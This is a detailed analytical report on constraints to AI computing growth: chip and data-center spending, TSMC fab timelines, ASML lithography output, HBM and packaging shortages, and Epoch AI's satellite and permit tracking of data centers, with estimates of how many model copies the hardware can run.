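These numbers apply if every chip is in a working 72-chip rack and only serves Kimi K2.6 or a similar model. But companies also use chips for training and research, and some racks were probably not yet installed. The number of copies that keep their long contexts in memory could be higher, as on a single rack.

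On the other hand, these racks made up only about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. If all the other chips could run as many copies per unit of arithmetic speed, the range would rise to between 35 million and 1.4 billion copies. Many of those other chips are older and would probably run fewer.

Actual use was much lower than the highest estimate. Exponential View, a technology research publisher, estimates that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, counting both input and output. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, that amounts to about 16 million copies writing at 35 tokens a second. The racks could easily handle this number with short inputs, but not if every request had 128,000 input tokens. Epoch AI finds that use is growing about 10x a year, roughly three times as fast as capacity, though it has much weaker evidence on demand than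 on supply.

Leading companies can grow only so much by taking over chips from other users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the running total at the end of 2025. If two companies start with a 20 percent share and that share grows by a third each year, it will reach about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow only slightly faster than the supply of new chips.

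### Paying for the growth

Most of the money for new chips comes from a few large cloud companies. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow (the cash their businesses generate before such investment) in the third quarter of the year. Capital expenditure was growing about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash*.

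Forecasts of capital spending for 2026 rose during the year. Finviz's *AI Overdrive* cites Goldman Sachs analysts who put Wall Street's average forecast for the large cloud companies at $667 billion, about 92 percent of their operating cash flow. In July, FactSet (2026) expected the five companies to spend more than $690 billion in their 2026 financial years. These comparisons somewhat overstate the cost of AI because, as Poleg points out in *Hyperscaler capex as a share of operating cash flow*, company accounts also include capital spending on things other than AI.

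The companies can spend more than their cash flow by borrowing, leasing equipment or selling shares, and Alphabet recently raised $85 billion in a share sale. But if the trends in capital expenditure and cash flow continue, the companies will need outside money for about 28 percent of their capital expenditure one year after it overtakes cash flow, and for almost half after two years.

If investors refused to provide outside funding, spending could grow only as fast as cash flow. Epoch AI finds that the computing power AI chips provide per dollar has historically grown about 30 percent a year. With spending growing 23 percent a year, the computing capacity added each year would then grow about 1.6x annually and double every 18 months, half the present pace. Capacity could grow faster if income from AI grew faster or if a new generation of chips improved more than usual, as in 2025.

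Even if investors were willing to keep spending more, the size of the world economy would eventually limit them. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Five more years of 70 percent annual growth would bring it to about $14 trillion, more than a tenth of the world's present output. If chips kept improving at the usual rate, spending would have to more than double each year for computing power to grow 4x a year, as OpenAI's has. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

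## Company records on chip plants and lithography machines

Money for AI chips helps only if there are chip plants, or fabs, to make them, and fabs take much longer to build than data centers. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a 2026 interview that a fab takes two to three years to build and a data center less than one. Amazon has built some data centers in eight months. The supply of lithography machines for fabs also grows slowly, since only ASML makes the most advanced ones.

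### From bare ground to full output

Builders first put up the chip plant and its clean room, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. The chip maker then installs its machines and runs test wafers until enough of the chips work. It starts volume production only after that, and output keeps rising for several quarters.

TSMC's Arizona site has fabs at all of these stages. In July 2026 its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the first fab was running and its share of working chips was as good as at TSMC's flagship in Taiwan, according to The Korea Times' *TSMC expects 'strong, multi-year' demand for AI chips* (2026). He said the second was about to receive its equipment, builders were working on the third, and preparation had started for a fourth. TSMC now plans high-volume production at the second fab for the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes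 Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). If TSMC keeps to that schedule, equipping and qualifying a finished building takes about a year.

Chip plants in Taiwan seem to reach production faster. In October 2026 TSMC announced another fab in the city of Tainan for its 3-nanometer process, which most new AI chips use. Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that production is due in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. That date is a target, and TSMC may have begun preparing before the announcement, so the full interval is probably longer.

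Huang says Arizona is short of construction workers, and RecentlyHeard's *TSMC Is Accelerating Arizona Fab Buildout To Capitalize On AI Demand* (2026) puts the cost of building a fab in the United States at four to five times the cost in Taiwan. Taiwan is short of land, but TSMC can't simply move its newest processes elsewhere, because its research and production staff have to work closely together until a process is stable.

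Output then takes time to build up. TSMC began high-volume production on its 2-nanometer process in late 2025. The process brought in its first revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and accounted for 8 percent of wafer revenue in the third. TSMC expects its 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027.

Part of the delay is the time it takes to process a wafer. Patel says a 3-nanometer wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, 20 of them with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with dozens of other steps between one EUV round and the next. If each round took a day, the wafer would spend ten weeks in the plant. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the processor wafers for an AI chip about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. A new fab's first good wafers therefore become AI chips ready for customers to install roughly four months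 later. The long cycle also makes it slower to reach full output, since engineers who adjust an early step must wait weeks to learn whether the chips improved.

TSMC can convert existing 5-nanometer lines to 3-nanometer production, which is quicker than building a new plant. This gives AI chip designers more of the wafers they want but reduces 5-nanometer capacity.

### Why lithography machines are slow to multiply

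An EUV machine fires lasers at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Each droplet turns into a plasma that gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine directs it with mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. The light bounces off a mask that carries the chip's pattern and onto the wafer. During the exposure, the mask and wafer move in opposite directions, accelerating at up to nine times the force of gravity. Each new layer must line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometers.

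Very few people can build these parts. Patel thinks each machine needs about 18 Zeiss mirrors, so 65 machines a year would need about 1,200, and a small flaw can ruin a mirror. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss make them. ASML's supply chain also includes more than 10,000 other firms. After assembling a machine in the Netherlands, ASML takes it apart, flies it to the customer, rebuilds it and tests it again, which takes many months.

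ASML shipped 44 EUV machines in 2025 and planned about 65 for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). These figures exclude its newer High-NA machines, which it still sells in very small numbers. In July 2026 ASML said it would raise EUV capacity by nearly a third a year for two years, though it was still "investigating" the second increase. *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reports that customers had already booked almost all of the expanded capacity through 2027.

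The table adds these machines to a starting total of 275, the midpoint of the 250 to 300 that Patel says chip makers already had, and assumes that nobody retires any.

| Year | EUV machines made | Machines in use at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | about 275 |
| 2026 | about 65 | 340 |
| 2027 | about 85 | 425 |
| 2028 | about 110 | 535 |

Annual production grows 2.5x in three years, while the number of machines in use grows only about 1.25x a year. Patel had expected ASML to make just over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. ASML's July plan would reach that rate about two years sooner, which is a good reason not to treat any forecast of its output as a physical limit.

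Some of the current increase uses capacity that ASML prepared earlier. *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026) recounts that the company could meet only about half of demand at the peak of the Covid boom, and then planned an expansion it could activate when needed. ASML is also building each machine faster. TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports a cut from 22 weeks to 15 or 16 in the time between starting production and shipping, partly through less testing. The same clean rooms could then produce about 40 percent more machines. ASML can't repeat that saving many times, though, and customers still wait more than a year for a machine after ordering it.

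Lithography machines are also getting faster. ASML's current standard model is rated at 230 wafers an hour, and the version due in early 2027 at 260. A 1,000-watt light source, up from 600 watts, should allow about 330 an hour by 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026). At that rate, new machines gain roughly 10 percent in speed a year. Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* warns that the stronger source may not ship until after 2030, because it also needs new lasers, optics, moving stages and a way to remove twice as many tin droplets. ASML also sells upgrades for older machines, which add capacity without taking more clean-room space. If the upgrades and new models together raise average speed by 4 to 10 percent a year, total lithography capacity grows by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.4 a year.

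### Machines per gigawatt

How many AI chips that capacity could produce depends on how much lithography each chip needs. Patel's estimate starts from a gigawatt of data-center capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips:

- 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometers, with 20 EUV exposures each, need 1.1 million exposures.
- 6,000 wafers at 5 nanometers and 170,000 memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
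- One machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time.

A year has 8,760 hours, so one machine makes 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 = 591,000 exposures a year. Dividing 2 million by that gives 3.4 machines, which matches Patel's "three and a half". The speed is the most doubtful input, because ASML's rated speed is 230 wafers an hour, three times as high. At that speed, a gigawatt a year would need only 1.1 machines. But real chip layers often need longer exposures than the ratings assume, and many machines in use are older models, so the true number is probably closer to Patel's 3.5 than to 1.1.

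Even on his numbers, AI uses only part of the world's lithography capacity. The 275 machines in use at the end of 2025 could support 79 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if they made nothing else. The research firm Gartner puts the total capacity of the world's AI data centers, built up over several years, at about 44 gigawatts in late 2026. Most EUV exposures still go into phones, personal computers and other products.

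The machines are also cheap compared with the data centers they support. Three and a half of them cost about $1.2 billion and support a gigawatt of data center, which costs about $50 billion. AI companies could therefore pay several times the present price for a lithography machine without adding much to their total costs. A higher price would give ASML and Zeiss a strong reason to train more people to make mirrors, though it wouldn't increase the number made next year.

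### How AI chips outgrow the machines

Lithography capacity is growing about 1.3x a year, while the AI computing power added each year grows about 2.5x. Both can be true because the number of wafers is only one of three things that determine how much computing power the fabs supply:

growth in AI computing power = growth in wafers × growth in AI's share of them × growth in computing power per wafer

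If wafer production and computing power per wafer each grow 1.3x a year, AI's share of wafers has to grow about 1.5x a year to supply the rest of the growth in AI computing power. That share has had plenty of room to grow. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers (3 to 5 nanometers). The same companies used over 90 percent of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so the supply of wafers wasn't what limited them that year.

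Taking wafers from phones and computers works only until AI has all the wafers it can get. If AI starts with 12 percent and its use of wafers grows by a factor of *a* each year while the supply grows by *w*, the number of years until its share reaches a ceiling *c* is:

ln(*c* ÷ 0.12) ÷ ln(*a* ÷ *w*)

In the simplest case, computing power per wafer does not improve, so *a* is 2.5. With *w* at 1.3, AI would use every advanced wafer after 3.2 years, around the middle of 2028. The table shows what happens if computing power per wafer does improve, and if other products keep half of the wafers.

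| Growth in computing power per wafer | Years until AI uses all wafers | Years until AI uses half |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 1.3x a year | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 1.6x a year | 11.5 | 7.8 |

The bottom row uses the historical improvement per chip, which overstates the improvement per wafer because part of the gain came from putting more silicon into each product. Nvidia's B200, for example, joins two large pieces of silicon where earlier chips had one, so it takes up more of the wafer. The middle row is a more reasonable guess, but the answer is very sensitive to how fast computing power per wafer grows, and nobody has published a good measurement of that.

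The starting share may also be too low. Epoch AI's 12 percent covers AI processors but leaves out the ordinary processors and network chips used alongside them, many of which now need advanced wafers too. If those chips doubled the starting share to 24 percent, both figures in the middle row would fall by 1.8 years. Sometime between 2027 and 2030, AI would run out of wafers to take.

Patel thinks this has already happened. He says makers of phones and computers have no more capacity to give up, and points out that Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. But a company can be the largest customer without using most of the wafers. His claim is more convincing for the 3-nanometer process alone. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moving their processors to that process at about the same time, with the network chips that connect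 them moving too. Epoch AI's figure also includes the older processes that many AI chips still used in 2025. So there can be a severe shortage at 3 nanometers while there is still room in the wider pool of wafers.

TSMC can ease that shortage by moving phone chips to newer lines. Apple, which used most of the 3-nanometer capacity a year earlier, is switching to 2 nanometers, and the lines it used can then make AI chips. Phone buyers lose nothing, so AI companies can get more wafers this way than by outbidding phone makers for the same lines. How quickly this happens depends on how fast TSMC can open 2-nanometer plants.

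Older fabs could also make newly designed AI chips on 7-nanometer lines, which don't need EUV machines. Patel accepts that this might happen if computing power becomes valuable enough. The resulting chips would do less work for the same electricity. A model would also have to be spread over more of them, and sending data between chips is much slower than moving it within one. Better connections between chips account for much of Blackwell's lead over Hopper in serving models, and Patel says 7-nanometer chips could include only some of those improvements.

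Once AI takes all the wafers it can, the computing power added each year can grow only as fast as wafer supply and computing power per wafer combined. If each grows 1.3x a year, yearly additions would grow 1.7x a year and double every 16 months, compared with every 9 months now. With no improvement per wafer, doubling would take more than two and a half years, and with a 1.6x yearly improvement it would take 11 months. Growth in the stock of installed chips would also slow, but a few years later. These figures assume that chip makers keep expanding at the pace they have announced.

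### Why chip makers expand cautiously

Chip makers partly choose that pace. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called the growth in demand "insane" in June 2026 and admitted that customers wanted more than TSMC could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). But several past booms left chip makers with expensive fabs that were half empty. The analyst Ben Bajarin says they don't want to own capacity they can't use seven or eight years from now (Tom's Hardware, *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*).

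Chipmakers also have trouble knowing how much demand is real. During a shortage, a company that needs 100,000 chips may order 100,000 from each of two suppliers, then cancel one order when the shortage eases. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, believes chip executives can see essentially nothing of final demand.

Patel says this caution compounds along the supply chain. Nvidia plans for a little less than AI companies ask for, and each supplier behind it trims the number again. If four companies in a row each planned for 90 percent of what their customer wanted, the last would build for only 66 percent of the original demand. When wafers are scarce, TSMC also prefers to supply its customers' ordinary server processors before the same customers' AI chips, because it expects steadier orders for the server processors.

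Suppliers have become more willing to expand during 2026. TSMC plans to spend between $60 billion and $64 billion on plants and equipment this year, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that it has nearly 20 fab projects under way. In October ASML said that its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that it was seeking ways to exceed the 30 percent increase for 2028. Some customers already want to order machines for 2029 and 2030, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). The 1.3x figure could therefore be too low. But a machine takes more than a year to arrive and a fab two to three years to build, so a decision in late 2026 to expand much faster would mostly affect output from 2029 on.

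### Terafab

Elon Musk has complained that there is a "maximum rate" at which existing chip makers are comfortable expanding. In response, his companies SpaceX and Tesla are building Terafab, a chip complex in Grimes County, Texas. It would make, package and test processors and memory on one site, for robots, cars, and data centers on Earth and in space. Intel joined in April 2026 and is providing its 14A manufacturing process.

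Musk wants Terafab to make a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of AI computing capacity a year, more than 20 times Gartner's figure for all the world's current AI data centers. The finished complex would cover about 9.3 million square meters. NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?* (2026) puts the first phase at $16.8 billion and the total at $55 billion to $119 billion over as many as four phases.

Patel estimates that making a terawatt of chips a year would take 3,500 EUV machines, over 30 years of production at the rate ASML hopes to reach in 2028. Even if every machine ran at its full rated speed, Terafab would need about 1,100, or ten years of ASML's entire output. The $119 billion would also fall short, since at $400 million per machine it would buy about 300 and leave nothing for buildings or other equipment. The first phase alone looks much more realistic. TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on 12 plants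 and a research center in Arizona, or about $22 billion per plant, so the first phase's $16.8 billion might pay for one fab of ordinary size.

Construction started in October 2026, and photographs in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026) show buildings going up by the end of November. SpaceX hopes to make a first test chip in May or June 2027 at a separate research plant in Austin. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026) reports that Musk is aiming for volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, with what he called "big error bars". That would be 21 to 26 months after construction began, near the fast end of Patel's range, though the companies involved have never run an advanced fab. Unofficial sources expect Terafab's first EUV machine in mid-2027, which would leave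 about 15 months to prepare for production. That is only slightly more than TSMC has allowed for its second Arizona fab, where it can draw on a workforce that already runs a fab next door.

An experienced operator could shorten the learning period. TSMC has held early talks about using part of the site, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any fab it joined. Musk says his companies will run Terafab themselves and might sublet some space to TSMC. The two sides had announced no agreement by late October.

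Terafab also has to compete with TSMC, Samsung and memory makers for EUV machines. ASML says its expansion plan already accounts for Terafab's needs, so the Texas plant adds little to the total number of machines expected by 2028. Unless ASML raises its output again, each machine Terafab gets leaves one fewer for the other chipmakers.

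## Component accounts of memory and packaging

In 2024 and 2025, memory and packaging limited AI chip production more than processor wafers did. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents the most detailed public record of these components, a database released that May. The database covers the US designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

### Counting the parts in each chip

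Epoch AI estimates component use by multiplying the number of chips sold by the amount of each component in a chip. Suppose Nvidia ships a million B300s in a quarter, each with 288 gigabytes of HBM. If 5 percent of packages fail, the memory inside them is lost too, so making the chips takes 1 million × 288 ÷ 0.95, or about 303 million gigabytes.

To work out when the designers used those parts, Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts two-thirds of the 303 million gigabytes in the previous quarter, because chips ship eight weeks after they are packaged. It also adds chips that designers made but hadn't sold, such as the 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that Nvidia was left with when US export rules changed in April 2025.

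Epoch AI then compares this use with its own estimates of world supply. For packaging, it draws a straight line between analysts' year-end figures for TSMC's CoWoS capacity. For HBM, it divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's estimated market share, then checks the quarterly estimates against annual totals of about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

The annual results agree fairly well with outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia bought 69 percent of the world's HBM in 2025, and the research firm TrendForce puts the share at 68 percent. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI takes some of its supply figures from the same analysts. The quarterly figures are less reliable, and those for late 2025 depend heavily on when Nvidia bought the parts in its $21.4 billion of inventory.

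### From packaging to memory

The table gives the share of world supply that the four designers used in selected quarters.

| Quarter | CoWoS packaging | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 (Q4) | 98% | 64% |
| Early 2025 (Q1) | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging was the tightest input until early 2025. TSMC then nearly doubled its packaging capacity over the year, and HBM became the tightest input. The shift was slightly less clear-cut than it appears in the table, because the type of CoWoS packaging that Nvidia's Blackwell chips need stayed scarce while stocks of an older type built up.

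Chinese companies also contributed to the HBM shortage by stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that December. The controls then freed much of that supply for American designers. World HBM sales grew by $17 billion in 2025, while the four designers' purchases grew by about $19 billion, so roughly $2 billion of their growth came from memory that other buyers would have taken. The four designers already buy 97 percent of supply, so they can't repeat that gain.

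Spending on components more than doubled, and memory accounted for most of the increase.

| Component | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | 2.3x |
| Packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | 2.1x |
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | 2.6x |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | 1.9x |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion | 2.4x |

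HBM made up about half of component cost at the start of 2024 and about two-thirds by the end of 2025, largely because each chip carries more of it, up from 80 gigabytes on an H100 to 288 on a B300. A component's share of cost doesn't show whether it limits production, though. Packaging was the tightest input in 2024, when it made up only 18 percent of component cost.

Memory is likely to become even more expensive. Analysts at Macquarie expect HBM prices to more than double in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高* (2026). If HBM had cost twice as much in 2025 and nothing else had changed, the components for the same chips would have cost $84 billion.

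### Why HBM is slow to expand

HBM is a form of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, and it competes with ordinary DRAM for the same wafers. According to Micron, HBM needs about three times the wafer area of ordinary DDR5 DRAM for the same capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that an HBM4 chip has 256 blocks of memory working in parallel, compared with 32 on a DDR5 chip. The data paths, power supply and vertical wiring for these blocks take up space that could otherwise store data. The ratio rises with each generation and could reach nearly four with HBM4, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026).

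SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall* notes that the amount of data a DRAM chip stores per unit of area once doubled every 18 months, but has only doubled in the last decade. Memory makers can no longer rely on denser chips to increase output as they once did, so they need many more wafers to make much more memory.

Stacking memory chips wastes some of them. If one bad layer ruins a stack and each layer succeeds 99 percent of the time, 92 percent of 8-layer stacks work, but only 89 percent of 12-layer stacks do. Actual results can be much worse. *What Comes After HBM* (Morehead 2026) reports that as few as 75 percent of 12-layer HBM3E stacks work, which implies a success rate of about 97.6 percent per layer. At that rate, only 68 percent of 16-layer stacks would work. Micron sees "a good path" to 16 layers but a lot of work after that. SK Hynix says the permitted thickness of a stack will limit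 the number of layers until makers adopt a new way of bonding them.

Memory makers can increase HBM output quickly by converting lines that make ordinary DRAM. A Samsung executive said in September that HBM could be nearly 30 percent of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20 percent in 2026, and some forecasters expect almost 40 percent by 2029. On those figures, conversion alone would multiply HBM output by 1.5 in 2027 and by about 1.15 a year in 2028 and 2029. If new plants and better processes also raised total DRAM output by 20 percent a year, HBM output would grow 1.8x in 2027 and 1.4x a year in 2028 and 2029.

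The 20 percent is an assumption, and the true figure depends on how fast new plants open. A plant costs $15 billion to $20 billion and typically takes several years to become operational, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. Output can jump when a new plant opens. SK Hynix expected its DRAM sales volume to grow about 25 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026, and its M15X plant was due to reach full output by the end of that quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026).

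Memory makers could afford to expand faster. *SK Hynix says memory shortage will last through 2030* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix will spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity this year and return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of the payout comes from a one-time investment gain. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines. The market research firm IDC (2026) blames part of the shortage on "deliberate supply discipline", meaning that producers put profit ahead of volume.

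Memory makers have reason to be careful. In the 2023 slump, Samsung cut production by half, and SK Hynix and Micron sold memory for less than it cost to make.

### How long the shortage might last

In October 2026, SK Hynix (2026) forecast that demand for memory would exceed supply through 2030. It had signed long-term contracts for more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) reports that the company described its DRAM and HBM on its earnings call as "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that included sales it was still negotiating.

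The other two producers are in a similar position. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) reports that Micron has sold 75 percent of its 2027 HBM output and that, by a Korean investment firm's estimate, Samsung has sold almost 80 percent of its 2027 memory output.

The size of the shortage is less clear. SK Hynix says that customers want twice as much HBM as it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). But its chairman, Chey Tae-won, expects production to fall only about 20 percent short of demand until at least 2030. His figure is for wafer supply in general, which may explain most of the difference. Duplicate orders may also inflate the HBM figure.

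SK Hynix benefits when people expect a long shortage, because customers who fear running out are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. Its operating profit was 80 percent of revenue in the third quarter. Its shares had lost just over half their value since the middle of the year, as investors worried that AI spending would slow, but rose 10.9 percent after the October results. The signed contracts are decent evidence that memory will be in short supply in 2027 and 2028, but the forecast for 2030 deserves much less weight.

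Several analysts worry about a future glut of memory. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, a September analysis for the policy institute CSIS, raises the risk that the present shortage will lead to overcapacity. Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, expects the turning point in 2028, when a new wave of plants begins to increase output. Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, thinks the real danger may come only when the new factories start up. A glut would make it cheaper to run copies of digital minds for a while. But if makers responded as they did in 2023, they would cut production and delay the next plants, which would slow growth in later years.

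### Packaging since 2025

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, but the midpoints of analysts' estimates rise from 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of just over 106,000 for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) relays Taiwanese press reports of 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. Capacity roughly doubles in one year in the Tom's Hardware figures and in two years in TecnoAndroid's.

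Demand has absorbed all of the new capacity so far. In July, TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that packaging and TSMC's two newest processes were all in short supply. In October, TSMC promised to provide enough packaging for its customers, but it is reportedly also considering raising the price by up to 20 percent, which would be difficult if supply had caught up with demand.

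Each chip also needs more packaging than before. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026) describes packages growing from about 4,700 square millimeters today to 12,000 in 2028. A standard wafer of about 70,700 square millimeters has room for at most 15 of the current packages but only 5 of the larger ones. The larger packages hold far more computing power, so the number of chips will be an even less accurate measure of growth than it is now. Testing a Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long as testing a Hopper, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

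Chip designers have some alternatives to TSMC. The Taiwanese analysts estimate that Intel's rival packaging method could provide the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028.

Packaging was already short in 2024 and was the tightest input at the start of 2025. By the end of that year the tightest input was memory, and 3-nanometer wafers may be next. Because the limit can change this quickly, the memory shortage of 2026 is weak evidence about what will limit growth in 2036. The time it takes to expand each input is probably a better guide. Packaging equipment arrives within about nine months of an order, and TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity in a year. Memory plants and fabs take at least two years to build, so shortages of memory or wafers should last longer.

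### Copies under a memory limit

A memory shortage would limit language model copies with long contexts much more than other copies, because a longer context increases the memory needed for the cache faster than it adds arithmetic. If computing power kept growing 2.5x a year while high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew only 1.4x, the memory available for each unit of arithmetic would fall by 44 percent a year. The number of long-context copies that fit in HBM would double about every two years, while the number of H100-equivalents would double every nine months.

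Chip designers have so far been putting more memory on each chip. This helps copies that run with long contexts, but when the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips can be built, using more of it per chip means building fewer chips.

Moving paused copies to ordinary memory helps less than it used to, because manufacturers have shifted wafers from ordinary memory to HBM. A 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit cost about $392 in August 2026, up from $110–140 a year earlier. At those retail prices, the cost of the memory to hold one paused copy of Kimi K2.6 with a 128,000-token context rose from $15–20 to about $55.

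Memory limits would constrain brain emulations most, since they can share so little. Epoch AI uses a price of $12 to $15 a gigabyte for an older generation of HBM. At that price, the $35 billion HBM market of 2025 would buy 2.3 to 2.9 million terabytes. An emulation that tracks individual neurons and their spikes needs about 8,000 terabytes, so all the HBM sold that year would hold roughly 300 of them.

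Designers of language models can reduce their memory needs by shrinking the cache, an option that emulations may lack. Another ninefold reduction, like the one from Llama 3 70B to Kimi K2.6, would make up for the difference between 1.4x and 2.5x annual growth for nearly four years.

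## Satellite and permit records of data-center construction

AI chips need a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them. The big data centers cover hundreds of acres, and builders usually have to file public permits for them, so outsiders can track data centers more directly than chip sales.

### Counting fans from orbit

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Its analysts look for rows of cooling units with fans on top, a line of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation close by, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have.

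The cooling units are the most useful of these, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. The analysts count the units, estimate the capacity of each from the number and size of its fans, and calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the maximum power the computing equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying IT power by 1.2 to 1.4 gives the power of the whole site. Dividing IT power by the power needed for each chip and its share of the server gives the number of chips, though Epoch AI often has to infer the chip model from what the owner was buying at the time.

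One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these fans, the model estimates 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implies. Permits also show what builders plan. Diesel generators need air-quality permits, and the applications list the number and size of the generators and often include blueprints.

Epoch AI thinks its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. The estimates can be far off when it misidentifies the cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it first mistook another kind of cooler for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building it now puts at 369 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans, so estimates for them depend on permits and chip counts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking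 Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how it reads the images, which makes that step hard for others to repeat.

Satellite images also don't show the servers inside a building. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four of the eight buildings at Abilene, OpenAI's site in Texas, were operational. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips, said that 200 megawatts were running, which is only two buildings. Where's Your Ed At's *Where Are All the Data Centers*, by a commentator scornful of the whole buildout, cites unnamed sources who described a third building as complete but with barely any equipment inside. The skeptic was right on this point, and the satellite estimate was twice the actual number. But Oracle had delivered six buildings by September, so the estimate was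 only months early.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites. The November estimate was 45 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. At the end of March, the estimate had been 26 percent. The share rose mostly because Epoch AI found more sites, so the database total is a poor guide to how fast the world's computing power is growing.

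### The largest-site record

Epoch AI looked for the biggest sites first, so its data on the largest single site are more reliable. In June 2026 it reported that the computing capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year, from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus. The trend is based on ten data points. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates to allow for likely errors, the growth rate mostly came out between 2.3x and 5.1x a year.

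Part of the growth came from better chips, so the record for IT power better measures how fast builders are enlarging the biggest sites. It has doubled every ten months, or 2.3x a year.

Epoch AI expected that after SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis reached 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, no other site would be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. It expected the computing capacity of the largest site to return to its trend around the end of that year, when QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion would each reach about 3.5 million H100-equivalents or more.

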